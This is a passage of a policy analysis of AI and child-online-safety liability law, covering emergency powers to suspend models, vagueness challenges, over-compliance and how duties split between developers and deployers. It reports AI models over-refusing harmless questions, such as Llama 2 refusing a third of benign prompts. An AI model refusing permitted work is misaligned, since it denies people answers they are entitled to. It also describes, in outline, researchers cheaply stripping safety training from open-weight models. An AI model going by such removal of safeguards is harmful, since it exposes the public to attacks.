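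The argument was strongest against the version of the bill that Anthropic criticised, which required reasonable assurance and referred to guidance that a new state agency had not yet written. It is weaker against a duty of reasonable care, because a court would have asked only what a sensible developer would have done with the knowledge available. The argument also relies on the threat of liability after harm occurs, and a firm that can lose only $10 billion has too little incentive to prevent a disaster that causes $100 billion in damage.

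### Forty-five days, then ninety

The FRONTIER Act would give the federal government an emergency power. Developers would face no penalty for failing the bill's main safety standard, so this power would be the only way under the bill to stop them from using a dangerous model. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes how it would work:

1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
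2. The secretary can then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. It expires after 45 days.
3. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.

A provisional order followed by a final one could therefore stop a model for 135 days. Each order must list the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the risk passes. The developer can ask for a fast administrative hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. For comparison, Ofcom set a daily penalty of £200 in September for an unanswered information request.

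How early the secretary could act depends largely on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Suppose a public chatbot can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, but nobody is known to be planning an attack. The attack is not imminent in the ordinary sense, but the risk is present, so the secretary could arguably act. A developer would reply that Congress must have meant something more by "imminent", or every material risk from a model already in use would count. The courts would have to settle this, probably during an emergency.

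The commerce secretary would also need to learn of an imminent catastrophic risk before acting on it. For the largest developers, licensed assessors would have to refer such a risk to the secretary within 72 hours. For smaller ones, the government would rely mainly on incident reports, the developers' own risk reports and whistleblowers. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds, so an energy secretary whose laboratories discovered the danger would have to persuade the commerce secretary to act.

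### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published the confidential text of a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic agreed to rewrite a different part, which would have overridden some state laws, because the wording was "not precise enough".

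The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both require an imminent catastrophic risk before a model can be stopped. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary stop the model first, and the developer then argues to get it back, whereas Anthropic's draft keeps the model in use until a judge rules against it.

There are good reasons to involve a court early. A commerce secretary is a political appointee and might be tempted to suspend a company's model because the company had annoyed the president. Suspending a leading model by mistake could also cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars in a month. Going to court first need not be slow, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours.

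The weakness is the amount of evidence needed at the start. Ofcom already works under a similar rule. To obtain an interim order against a website, it must show a court that a breach is likely and that the danger is too serious to wait for a full investigation. Griffiths told the Lords that in practice this takes about as much evidence as a full order. He suggested letting Ofcom apply on reasonable suspicion if the matter is urgent and the public interest could be seriously harmed, and raised the possibility of a power to order urgent action without going to court first.

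The case for a lower threshold is stronger when a developer is about to publish a model's weights. A ruling even a few days after publication would be useless, because thousands of people may already have copies. A short provisional order would delay publication by a few weeks, and the developer could still publish if the government turned out to be wrong.

### Who knows about the danger

The laws differ in what an official has to prove and in who makes the first decision.

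| Law or bill | What the official must show | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety at Work Act | A real risk; the employer must then prove that it did what was reasonably practicable | An inspector, for a prohibition notice; a criminal court, for a prosecution |
| Online Safety Act | Inadequate assessment or measures | Ofcom |
| KOSA, 2025 text | A foreseeable harm, a feature that contributes to it, and a lack of reasonable care | A federal court |
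| SB 1047, final text | For a penalty, a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat; for a court order, a violation | A state court |
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | The commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent catastrophic risk | A court |

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March. In April its biologists find that a third of novices can complete a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus with the model's help, compared with almost none without it. The developer releases the model in June with a weak classifier. A man starts asking the model for help in August, and people begin to fall ill in October.

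In April, hardly anyone outside the company knows about the test. Under a duty like the one in the 1974 Act, the result would be strong evidence of a risk, and the company would have to justify its choice of safeguards. But an official would first have to learn about the test, which inspectors can't discover from the company's website.

After the June release, outsiders can test the model, so a government laboratory with enough biologists could discover the danger. The commerce secretary could then argue that the risk was present, but the company would probably answer that its classifier made a catastrophe unlikely. Under either federal bill, the government would have to win that argument, even though the company holds most of the evidence about how well the classifier works.

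By August the risk is imminent by any definition. The company may be able to see the man's conversations, but the government probably cannot see them unless the company or someone who knows him reports him. If the police do find out, they can arrest him under ordinary criminal law, and an order against the model would add little beyond protecting people from others like him. In October the victims can sue, and their lawyers can finally demand the April test results.

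A threshold of imminent catastrophe therefore suits the power to shut a model down, but it is too high for demanding information. An official could reasonably need very little evidence to demand test results, somewhat more to order better safeguards, and a great deal to suspend a model. Ofcom's fines of £30,000 to £100,000 for unanswered questions are a small-scale example of the first power, and they would need to be far larger to worry a frontier developer. The Senate proposal to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof of their precautions would come closest to the 1974 Act, because a developer would have to explain its precautions before the government had to prove that harm was imminent.

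## Vagueness and over-compliance

A developer that has to justify its precautions needs some idea of what would be enough. Opponents of both KOSA and SB 1047 complained that the bills left this unclear, usually by calling the duties "vague". The word covers three complaints: firms may be unable to tell what the law requires, officials may use loose wording to punish firms they dislike, and firms may do much more than the law requires to be safe.

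Suppose a state replaces its speed limits with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A driver may not know whether 50 miles per hour is legal on a wet road. A police officer may stop only cars with out-of-state plates, and nervous drivers may slow to 20. A numerical limit would remove the driver's uncertainty and much of the officer's discretion. But if the fine for going one mile per hour over the limit were $50,000, many people would still drive far below the limit.

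Online platforms can face the same incentive. Suppose a platform earns one cent from a post in which a woman describes her recovery from anorexia, and its lawyers see a one-in-a-million chance that the post will lead to a $50,000 penalty. The expected penalty is five cents, so deleting the post is more profitable, even if the platform understands the law perfectly. Clearer drafting would not change that, because the platform bears the risk while the woman and her readers get nearly all the benefit.

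### Why "reasonable care" usually survives

American courts can strike down a law for vagueness because the Constitution forbids punishing people without due process. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025), ordinary people must be able to understand what a criminal law prohibits, and the law must not encourage arbitrary enforcement. The Supreme Court considers the protection against arbitrary enforcement more important. It has struck down a ban on loitering, defined as staying in one place "with no apparent purpose", and a city's ban on gathering on the pavement in a way that annoyed passers-by. The second ban set no standard because people differ so much in what annoys them.

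US courts generally reject claims that words such as "reasonable" make a law too vague. In the Supreme Court case *Edmund Nash v. United States* (1913), a businessman convicted under antitrust law objected that he could go to prison for honestly misjudging what a jury would think. Justice Holmes answered that the law is full of cases in which "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. Surgeons and drivers make the same kind of estimate, with some help from professional practice and earlier cases.

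In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing law that covered crimes posing "a serious potential risk" of injury. But that law made judges imagine a typical version of each crime instead of examining what the defendant had done. Later decisions collected in Syfert's *Nash v. United States* confirm that courts may apply a loose standard to a defendant's actual conduct.

How precise a law must be also depends on what it regulates. Courts tolerate looser wording in economic regulation and in laws with only civil penalties, and demand more precision when a law might restrict speech. A duty of reasonable care in designing stepladders is therefore safe from a vagueness challenge. The same duty is more vulnerable when it governs what a social media feed recommends, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that platforms' choices about which views to carry can be protected expression.

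### The rulings on children's design laws

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, and NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued before it took effect. In 2024 three Ninth Circuit judges blocked its requirement that companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful material. The same judges ruled on other parts of the law in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), this time on vagueness grounds.

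The Act barred companies from using a child's data in ways they had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. California gave clear examples, such as using the data to connect a child with an abuser. Judge Milan Smith replied that the Act gave no guidance on the difficult cases of sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. The Act allowed some uses of data if they served "the best interests of children", a phrase from family law. A family judge applies that standard to one child after studying the child's circumstances, but a company would have had to apply it in advance to every child who might use its service. The court also worried that a company with millions of young users could be liable for one child's reaction.

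KOSA avoids some of these problems because it lists the harms and defines compulsive usage by its effect on activities such as sleep. A platform would still have to guess how much care is reasonable, but it would have a better idea of which harms to prevent.

Arkansas's Act 901 came closer to KOSA's wording. It prohibited platforms from using any design, algorithm or feature that they knew, or "should have known through the exercise of reasonable care", caused a user to buy a controlled substance, develop an eating disorder, attempt suicide or become addicted to the platform. In *NetChoice v. Griffin* (2025), Judge Timothy Brooks of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas found this provision likely unconstitutionally vague, because a violation depended on the sensitivities of some unspecified user. He also thought an objective negligence test does little to cure vagueness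 when a law affects speech.

NetChoice could use that last point against KOSA's foreseeability test, but Act 901 used reasonable care only to determine what a platform should have known. A platform that knew a feature had addicted one user had to stop using that feature, whatever precautions it took. KOSA requires reasonable care in preventing the harm, so it gives platforms a standard of conduct. Brooks's ruling against a related law, Act 900, suggests that this difference would matter to him. According to MediaPost's *Arkansas 'Addictive Practices' Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, he objected that a company could be liable for addicting a single child even if reasonable care would not have revealed the danger.

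Brooks also found that most of Act 901 probably violated the First Amendment, which is the more serious problem for KOSA. He gave the example of someone who searches YouTube for how to tie a noose. YouTube shows a crisis line first, then lets the user see the results. The Act might have made YouTube liable for offering that choice, and would have required it to treat this search differently from one for cat videos because of its content. But he thought a state could probably restrict autoplay, infinite scroll and appearance-altering filters. The autoplay case under KOSA therefore looks fairly safe, while a case over recommended dieting videos does not.

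The closest test of KOSA's language is in South Carolina. In February 2026, NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenged a state law that requires websites to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harms to minors, including compulsive usage. Governor McMaster and Attorney General Wilson opposed an injunction in April in their *Response to Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), and no ruling appears to have followed. NetChoice also sued over Vermont's law in November, arguing that its standard for checking ages is unclear and that a company has no safe harbour if it picks the wrong method, according to Sugue's *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (2026).

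EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* points out that the Vermont and South Carolina laws do not contain the phrases that led courts to block parts of California's code. The table is current as of early December 2026.

| State law | What it requires | Position |
|---|---|---|
| California design code | No "materially detrimental" use of children's data | Blocked as vague |
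| California design code | Estimate users' ages or give everyone children's privacy protections | Injunction lifted; back before the trial judge |
| California SB 976 | Limits on addictive feeds for minors | Largely upheld on appeal, September 2025 |
| Arkansas Act 901 | No feature that causes listed harms | Blocked as vague and as a restriction on speech |
| South Carolina design code | Reasonable care to prevent harms to minors | Challenge pending |
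| Vermont design code | Duty of care and age checks | Challenge pending; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Florida and Georgia access laws | Limits on children's use of social media | Appeals court sided with the states |

Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban* reports the Florida ruling, and Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) reports the Georgia one. ABC News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids’ use of social media restored* (2026) reports that a court also restored Ohio's restrictions in June 2026. These results are a little uncomfortable for critics of vague duties, because a rule that keeps children off a service is easy to understand but cuts them off from far more speech than a duty of careful design would. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*,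 is more optimistic about design rules, though she advises Common Sense Media, which supported California's code in court.

### Would platforms remove lawful material?

EFF makes the best-known argument about over-compliance. If a platform can be liable for content that someone later connects to anxiety, eating disorders or drug use, its safest response is to delete lawful posts or close the forums where people discuss those subjects. EFF expects the losses to include forums where people help each other recover from gambling or addiction. The American Civil Liberties Union also opposed the 2024 bill and brought more than 300 high school students to the Capitol to lobby against it. The bill also drew Republican and libertarian criticism. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky called it a "Pandora's box of unintended consequences" (Congressional Record, 2024), and the Cato Institute (2026) described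 the Senate version as an assault on free expression.

In reply, the sponsors point to the bill's search exception and its viewpoint rule. EDUCAUSE's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act* calls the viewpoint rule, new in 2025, a key revision. EFF calls it a "smokescreen", which is too strong because a platform could rely on the rule in court. But the rule restrains officials, and the platform deciding whether to delete the anorexia post worries about its own costs. Its software may also fail to tell advice on recovery from tips on starving. The search exception helps the post's author only if readers search for her, and most people see what a feed recommends.

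EFF also worries that elected state attorneys general would decide what teenagers should see, but that argument is much weaker now that the sponsors have removed their power to enforce the duty of care. Senator Ed Markey's concern is more apt. In *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026), he said the bill could be "weaponized against LGBTQ+ young people" and that the FTC's treatment of transgender children made this more worrying. A platform that expected to win under the viewpoint rule might still remove a support group to avoid spending two years answering the FTC's demands for documents.

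Dropping the duty of care does not prevent over-compliance. The House's KIDS Act, which has no such duty, requires policies on the "sale or use" of alcohol, cannabis and other products. EFF's *KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks* (2026) objects that this would pressure platforms to police ordinary conversation about these products.

### What firms have done under similar laws

Some evidence suggests that legal risk makes websites withdraw lawful services. In 2018 Congress made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Craigslist closed its entire personal ads section within days of the vote, although many of the ads were from people looking for ordinary dates. It was responding to the possibility of prosecution, as the new offence had not yet been enforced. By March 2021 federal prosecutors had used the offence once.

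There are more recent examples from Britain. In December 2024 the operator of LFGSS, a London cycling forum, announced that the forum and some 300 other small communities on the same software would close the day before the illegal-content duties began. The operator, a volunteer, cited the personal liability. A forum for hamster owners closed too. The programming site Lobsters planned to block British users but dropped the plan. After the children's duties began in July 2025, BBC journalists found that X and Reddit were hiding some posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine from users who had not proved their age.

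These cases show that over-compliance happens, but nobody seems to have measured how much lawful speech it has removed. Owners explained in their announcements what they feared, and several complained mainly about paperwork. A cycling forum could probably have complied with a short risk assessment, but its operator first had to find that out, and Ofcom's initial consultation on the illegal-content duties ran to about 1,700 pages. Other withdrawals were what the law intended, such as when harmful sites blocked British users after Ofcom contacted them.

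The largest platforms do not seem to have become extremely cautious. Ofcom found that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly, which is hard to reconcile with widespread removal of content. The British evidence suggests that over-compliance is most likely when a service earns its owner little or nothing, because the owner then has little reason to accept any legal risk.

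### The objections to SB 1047

Opponents of SB 1047 made similar arguments about models. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against the bill, saying it would expose developers to liability for other people's misuse and drive start-ups away. Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, told Wiener that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that the law should regulate uses. In August 2024 Fei-Fei Li warned in *Fortune* that the bill would harm open-source development and academic research, since universities depend on models that companies publish.

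The supporters' argument that negligence law already applied is a good reply to the complaint that reasonable care is an unknown standard. It is less convincing as a reply to concerns about over-compliance, because the Attorney General could have sued before anybody was hurt.

Two other objections were weaker than they sounded, because the bill put no duties on start-ups that only built products on existing models. Li also criticised the shutdown requirement, but in the final text it did not cover copies of a model held by other people.

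The open-weight developers had a better argument. A company that has published its weights cannot safeguard other people's copies, so it would have to show that publishing them was reasonable, a question no court had considered. Meta published Llama 3.1, then its largest model, in July 2024 while the bill was before the legislature. The release shows only that the pending bill did not deter Meta from publishing a model well below the bill's threshold, since training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

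### Withheld weights, delayed releases and refused questions

A developer over-complies if it withholds a model whose benefits to the public clearly exceed its risks. But if a model could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, a developer that kept the weights private would be doing what the law intended.

Suppose publishing a model's weights would be worth $500 million to the public but only $20 million to the developer, which has $10 billion to lose. If there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the model will contribute to a $100 billion disaster, the expected harm is $10 million, so publication would still benefit the public overall. The developer's expected liability is at most $1 million, so it publishes. But suppose the company's lawyers, with no past cases to guide them, put the chance at 1 in 200. Expected liability rises to $50 million, and the company does not publish. If the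 company instead expected to earn $2 billion by selling access to the model, it would do so on either estimate.

Over-compliance is therefore a greater threat to open-weight models than to paid products, for much the same reason that it led volunteer forums to close but not Facebook. Researchers and small firms that use published models for free would lose the most.

Delay is easier to observe, and it happens even without a duty of care. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests. It retrained a copy to see how dangerous an attacker could make the model in biology and hacking, and released the original in early August. A few weeks' delay for such a test looks like ordinary prudence, but a year's delay while lawyers waited for a regulator's first code would be harder to defend.

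Refusing questions may be the most common form of over-compliance, because a company gains almost nothing from answering any one question. If legal advice led the company in the earlier classifier example to refuse one harmless biology question in fifty instead of one in a thousand, wrongful refusals would rise from 200,000 a year to 4 million, and many of the people refused would be students, nurses and vaccine researchers. Companies have also been overcautious without a statute. When Paul Röttger and colleagues tested models on harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them outright. Those refusals came from how Meta trained the model, so a company would have to fix them whatever the law was.

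### Do the objections carry over?

The free-speech objection is weaker for duties aimed at catastrophic risk. A duty to protect model weights from theft, test a model for dangerous capabilities or check that a test environment has no internet connection restricts little speech. Courts would probably treat such rules as economic regulation and apply the more lenient vagueness test.

Two applications would still raise First Amendment problems. A duty that led a chatbot to refuse questions about viruses would affect what people can read, and a state that required refusals by topic would be regulating content. Publishing weights might also count as speech. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) notes that lower courts protect computer code if it communicates ideas. Some of those courts have asked whether a program can convey information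 to a human being, and nobody can learn much by reading billions of numerical weights. Source code therefore has a stronger claim to protection than weights, but a court could go either way.

The harm is also easier to define for frontier AI than for child safety. Reasonable people disagree about whether hurt feelings are a "material detriment", but not about whether fifty deaths are a catastrophe. A company under a child-safety duty often has to guess which harms count, whereas a frontier developer mostly has to guess how much precaution is enough. On the question of precaution, the vagueness objection is stronger for frontier developers than for social media companies, because frontier developers have few settled practices and no past cases to consult. The safeguards a developer chooses this year may be inadequate for the model it trains next year.

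This uncertainty probably would not make the duty unconstitutional, because a court would be judging a real model, its test results and its safeguards, as *Nash* allows. A developer might cite the 2015 sentencing case and argue that an "unreasonable risk" of a disaster that has never happened also has to be imagined. That argument would be strongest if a state had no test results and relied on speculation.

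Selective enforcement is a more serious worry. The FTC would have many platforms to choose from under KOSA, while a frontier law might cover half a dozen companies, each with its own political allies and opponents. An official who wanted to punish one of them could always find a precaution it had not taken. But the small number also makes unequal treatment easier to prove, because a company can compare its safeguards with those of its few rivals. That comparison requires the rivals' safeguards to be public, which is a good reason to combine a duty of care with SB 53's disclosure rules.

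### Codes, safe harbours, factors and thresholds

Legislatures have several ways to reduce these problems, but each remedy addresses only some of them.

| Remedy | Example | What it helps with | Drawback for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice with a safe harbour | UK Online Safety Act | Uncertainty and over-compliance | The code goes out of date, and firms may stop at its minimum |
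| List of factors | SB 1047 | Some uncertainty | Nobody knows how much each factor weighs until a court decides |
| Size threshold | SB 1047 and SB 53 | Over-compliance by small firms | No help to covered firms; may miss a small but dangerous model |
| Proof that the firm knew of the danger | Arkansas's rule on suicide content | Uncertainty and selective enforcement | Rewards firms that avoid testing |
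| Warning and time to fix the problem | California's design code, originally 90 days | Uncertainty and over-compliance | Useless once other people have copies of the weights |

A size threshold would have spared the cycling forum, and it has the fewest drawbacks of these remedies. Requiring knowledge makes a law clearer. Brooks found that Arkansas's separate rule on suicide content was probably not vague because it applied only to knowing and wilful violations, though he blocked it on free-speech grounds. For frontier developers, however, a knowledge requirement would do more harm than good because it would give them an incentive not to test.

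A safe harbour gives firms the most certainty, so its scope matters most. Unlike the British safe harbour, one in a frontier law could lapse after six months, or as soon as the developer learns of a danger that the code does not address. The regulator would have to keep updating the code, and developers would lose some certainty, but they would know when their protection ended.

Open-weight developers need to know before they publish a model whether they could be penalized for releasing it. A regulator could review a developer's tests, including attempts to retrain the model for harmful purposes, and have 30 days to object. If it didn't object, the developer would be safe from penalties over the decision to publish, though not from lawsuits by anyone the model later helped to injure. A 30-day wait is short compared with the months it takes to train such a model. It would be harder to find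 enough officials who could judge the tests in that time.

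## Developers, deployers and modified models

Even if a regulator had cleared a model's weights for publication, other people could retrain the model or build products on it, and the law would need to specify who is responsible for the results. This question seldom arises in child-safety law because the company behind a platform such as Instagram designs the feed, runs it and keeps records of who uses it, so it can take nearly every precaution itself. An AI product, by contrast, may involve a developer that trains the model, a firm that adapts it, an operator that offers it to the public as an app, and a user.

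### A companion app built on another firm's model

Suppose a twelve-person start-up offers a companion app. It pays a large developer for access to a general-purpose model on the developer's servers and trains the model further on romantic dialogue to make the characters warmer. One of its users is the 15-year-old boy who talks to a character for three hours most nights and has told it that he sees no point in being alive.

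| Precaution | Company best able to take it | What the other company can add |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model not to encourage self-harm | Developer | The start-up can choose a model that does well in tests |
| Keeping refusals intact after further training | Start-up | The developer can warn that retraining weakens them |
| Age checks | Start-up, when users sign up | The developer can require them by contract |
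| Crisis response | Start-up, which can show a helpline number or alert a parent | The developer can train the model to recognise warning signs |
| Monitoring | Start-up, for one user's habits over time | The developer can notice an app with unusually many suicidal conversations |

The developer receives the boy's messages but probably not his name or age, and it does not control what else appears on his screen. The start-up knows that he logs in every night but took no part in the original training.

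Refusals are the precaution each company is most likely to leave to the other. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that retraining a model can weaken its refusals even if the new training data are harmless. The start-up could therefore weaken the developer's safeguards by accident. A reasonable start-up would test the model again after retraining it.

Some apps also let users create characters for one another. On Character.AI, a user supplies a name and a description, but the company's programming and training data mostly determine the replies, according to allegations summarised in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (M.D. Fla. 2025). A creator could write that a character should never let anyone leave, but could not see the boy's conversations or learn his age. The app's operator can read the description and reject it.

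In Britain, Ofcom wrote in 2024 that a service where users share their own chatbots is a user-to-user service, and that the chatbots' output is user-generated content. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, doubts that the output counts as user-generated content, because other users never encounter what a chatbot writes in a private conversation.

### Weights that a stranger has altered

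Suppose instead that a developer publishes the weights of a powerful model trained to refuse help with cyberattacks. A hobbyist downloads a copy, trains away the refusals and uploads the result under a false name to a model-hosting site. Someone else runs this version on rented computers and follows its instructions to shut down several cities' water treatment plants, causing $600 million of damage. Such changes to a model can be cheap. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

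The same five precautions now look very different:

- **Training.** Only the developer could have limited what the model learned. This is the precaution most likely to survive the alteration, but it is difficult for hacking, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.
- **Refusals.** The developer supplied them and the hobbyist removed them.
- **Age checks.** The man's age is irrelevant, but an identity check might have deterred him. The hosting site could have required one, though anyone with a copy can pass it on.
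- **Crisis response.** Nobody can suspend his access. The site can delete the file once someone reports it, which stops only later downloads from that site.
- **Monitoring.** No company reads his conversations. The firm renting him computers knows how much he uses them, but normally not what for.

After the attacker, the hobbyist is most clearly to blame, but the victims might never find him and he could not pay $600 million. The developer is easy to find and may have the money, but it lost control of the model when it published the weights. A duty on the developer therefore has to cover what it did before release, including whether it tested the model with the refusals removed.

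### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally make the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply bear its cost. Lawyers call this party the least-cost avoider. For AI, the argument often favours placing duties on the model's developer.

If 400 companion apps used the same model and each operator spent $250,000 building a good detector for suicidal messages, the total cost would be $100 million. If the developer instead built one for $4 million and included it with the model, the total cost would fall by $96 million, and the detector would also protect users of apps whose operators would not have built one. The developer also knows the model best and usually has more money to compensate victims.

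The answer differs for other precautions, such as age checks. The developer would have to ask for identity documents from the users of 400 apps, none of whom have an account with it, while an operator can check ages at sign-up. The developer can still make age checks a condition of its contract and cut off operators that ignore it. It could put the same condition in the licence for published weights, but it would rarely find out who had broken it.

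A common objection to upstream duties is that developers cannot see every use. Someone who types "She has decided to die tonight, so write her goodbye letter" may be a novelist or a teenager at risk, and a developer that had to prevent every harmful reply would refuse both. An operator knows whether it runs writing software or a companion app, so a sensible rule might have the developer set strict defaults and make operators responsible for any they relax. The objection is weaker against a duty to test, because a developer can measure, without seeing anyone's conversations, what a model will do once its safeguards are removed.

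Strict liability for upstream developers would also discourage open release, because testing could not remove the legal risk and open release earns a company little to offset it. Under a reasonable-care standard, a developer that had tested the altered model and found little danger could publish it with a good defence. The benefits of open release are therefore a stronger argument against strict liability than against upstream duties in general.

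Rei-Anderson asks whether a model-hosting site such as Hugging Face could realistically assess the risks of the models it hosts if Britain extended the Online Safety Act to AI. The site would have to examine each model for possible illegality, which is much harder than moderating posts. A host is probably the least-cost avoider only when the task is to remove a file that someone has already identified as dangerous.

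### How the laws divide responsibility

The table applies the main laws and bills to the two examples.

| Law or bill | Companion app | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) and New York's companion law | Start-up, as the operator | Nobody |
| SB 1047, final text | Nobody, because the harm is not catastrophic | Original developer, on the likely reading |
| SB 53 | Nobody | Original developer, for its own framework and reports |
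| AI LEAD Act | Start-up and developer, each for its own design | Original developer for careless design; perhaps the hobbyist |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI draft | As the AI LEAD Act, plus a chatbot duty of care | As the AI LEAD Act |
| EU AI Act | Start-up for the app; developer for the model | Original developer |

SB 243 defines an operator as a person who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California, and New York's definition is similar. A start-up that runs such a platform is the operator even if another company trained the model. Federal bills often refer to providers instead. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the SAFE BOTs Act, now part of the House's KIDS Act, which would require chatbot providers to tell minors that they are talking to an AI. Placing duties on the company that runs the chatbot gives a family one obvious company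 to hold responsible, and that company can add its own filter if the model behaves badly. But the model's developer then has no duty to fix a fault that affects every app built on it.

While drafting SB 1047, California's legislators kept changing the point at which a modified model became someone else's responsibility. An early version counted dangerous capabilities even if they would appear only after fine-tuning, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A later draft set the threshold at a quarter of the computing used for the original model and would have made developers give others enough information to work out that figure, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. A California State Assembly committee analysis then described a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the final bill added a condition that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

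A firm that met both tests would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all the associated duties. Anyone who spent less than $10 million would have had no obligations, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the bill. In practice the spending threshold would have been higher at first, because if 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10²⁵ cost about $30 million.

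The hobbyist spent about $200, far less than $10 million, so the original developer would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care over his version. This makes sense, since the developer had supplied nearly all of the model's ability. But the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) appears to contain a drafting mistake. Its definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, it excludes the hobbyist's copy.

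A court would probably have found a way to read the bill as covering a modified copy. The bill required developers to explain how their tests dealt with later modifications, expressly including the removal of safeguards. It also counted a copy "combined with other software" as a derivative. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care that harm could be traced to its model, which is difficult once someone else has renamed and retrained it.

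SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to identify customers buying enough computing to train a covered model and to assess whether those customers intended to train one. A hobbyist would have needed far too little computing to trigger these checks.

SB 53 has no separate category for derivative models. It applies to a company that trains a frontier model, or starts to, and defines catastrophic risk in terms of that company's own development, storage, use or deployment of the model. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows similar wording in a mid-2025 version of the bill. Deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model, so a large developer's framework should address the risk of alteration, but the law places no duties on a hobbyist who alters the model.

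Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025, and Blackburn copied it into Title VII of her draft. PolicySoup lists the bill as still in the Judiciary Committee. It would allow suits over careless design as well as strict liability for defective systems. It defines design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could not argue that a dangerous capability was never part of the design.

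A deployer, such as a school that offers the companion app to pupils, would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The start-up's app is itself an AI system under the bill's broad definition, so the start-up would be the app's developer and would owe reasonable care over features such as age checks.

The definition of a substantial modification creates a problem for open-weight models. It covers only changes that the developer had not "authorized or reasonably anticipated". Open-weight developers now know that people remove refusals, so a hobbyist who does this might not have made a substantial modification. The hobbyist could then avoid being treated as a developer, and the original developer would lose its defence to strict liability, because that defence covers only harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification. A developer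 whose licence forbids removing refusals could reply that it had not authorised the change, but the more natural reading is that a substantial modification must be both unauthorised and not reasonably anticipated.

This result is defensible, since a developer should plan for tampering it expects, just as manufacturers already have to consider foreseeable misuse. But it would make the developer's liability depend on how common tampering is, which has little to do with how careful the developer was. If the bill applied only a reasonable-care standard to published weights, expected tampering would still count against a careless developer without making a careful one liable.

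The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably, so the large developer could not simply require the start-up to accept all the liability. If both were at fault, each would be liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The bill calls this joint and several liability, although that term normally means that a victim can collect the whole sum from either.

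According to summaries from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, both versions of the TRUMP AMERICA AI draft include the rule on deployers who modify or misuse a system. The March text combines it with the chatbot duty in Title I, which covers operation as well as design. That duty fits a company that both designs and operates its chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It is less clear how a court would divide the duty between a start-up and its supplier.

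The White House's March framework proposed nearly the opposite. It would bar states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* compares this to a liability shield similar in effect to Section 230. In the water example, the shield would cover the original developer even if it never tested a stripped copy. Whether the framework would also block ordinary damages claims depends on what "penalise" means.

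The EU AI Act places duties on each company in the chain. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to provide documentation of what their models can do to firms that build on them. Developers that publish weights under a free licence are exempt from this unless the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission has been able to fine model developers since August 2026.

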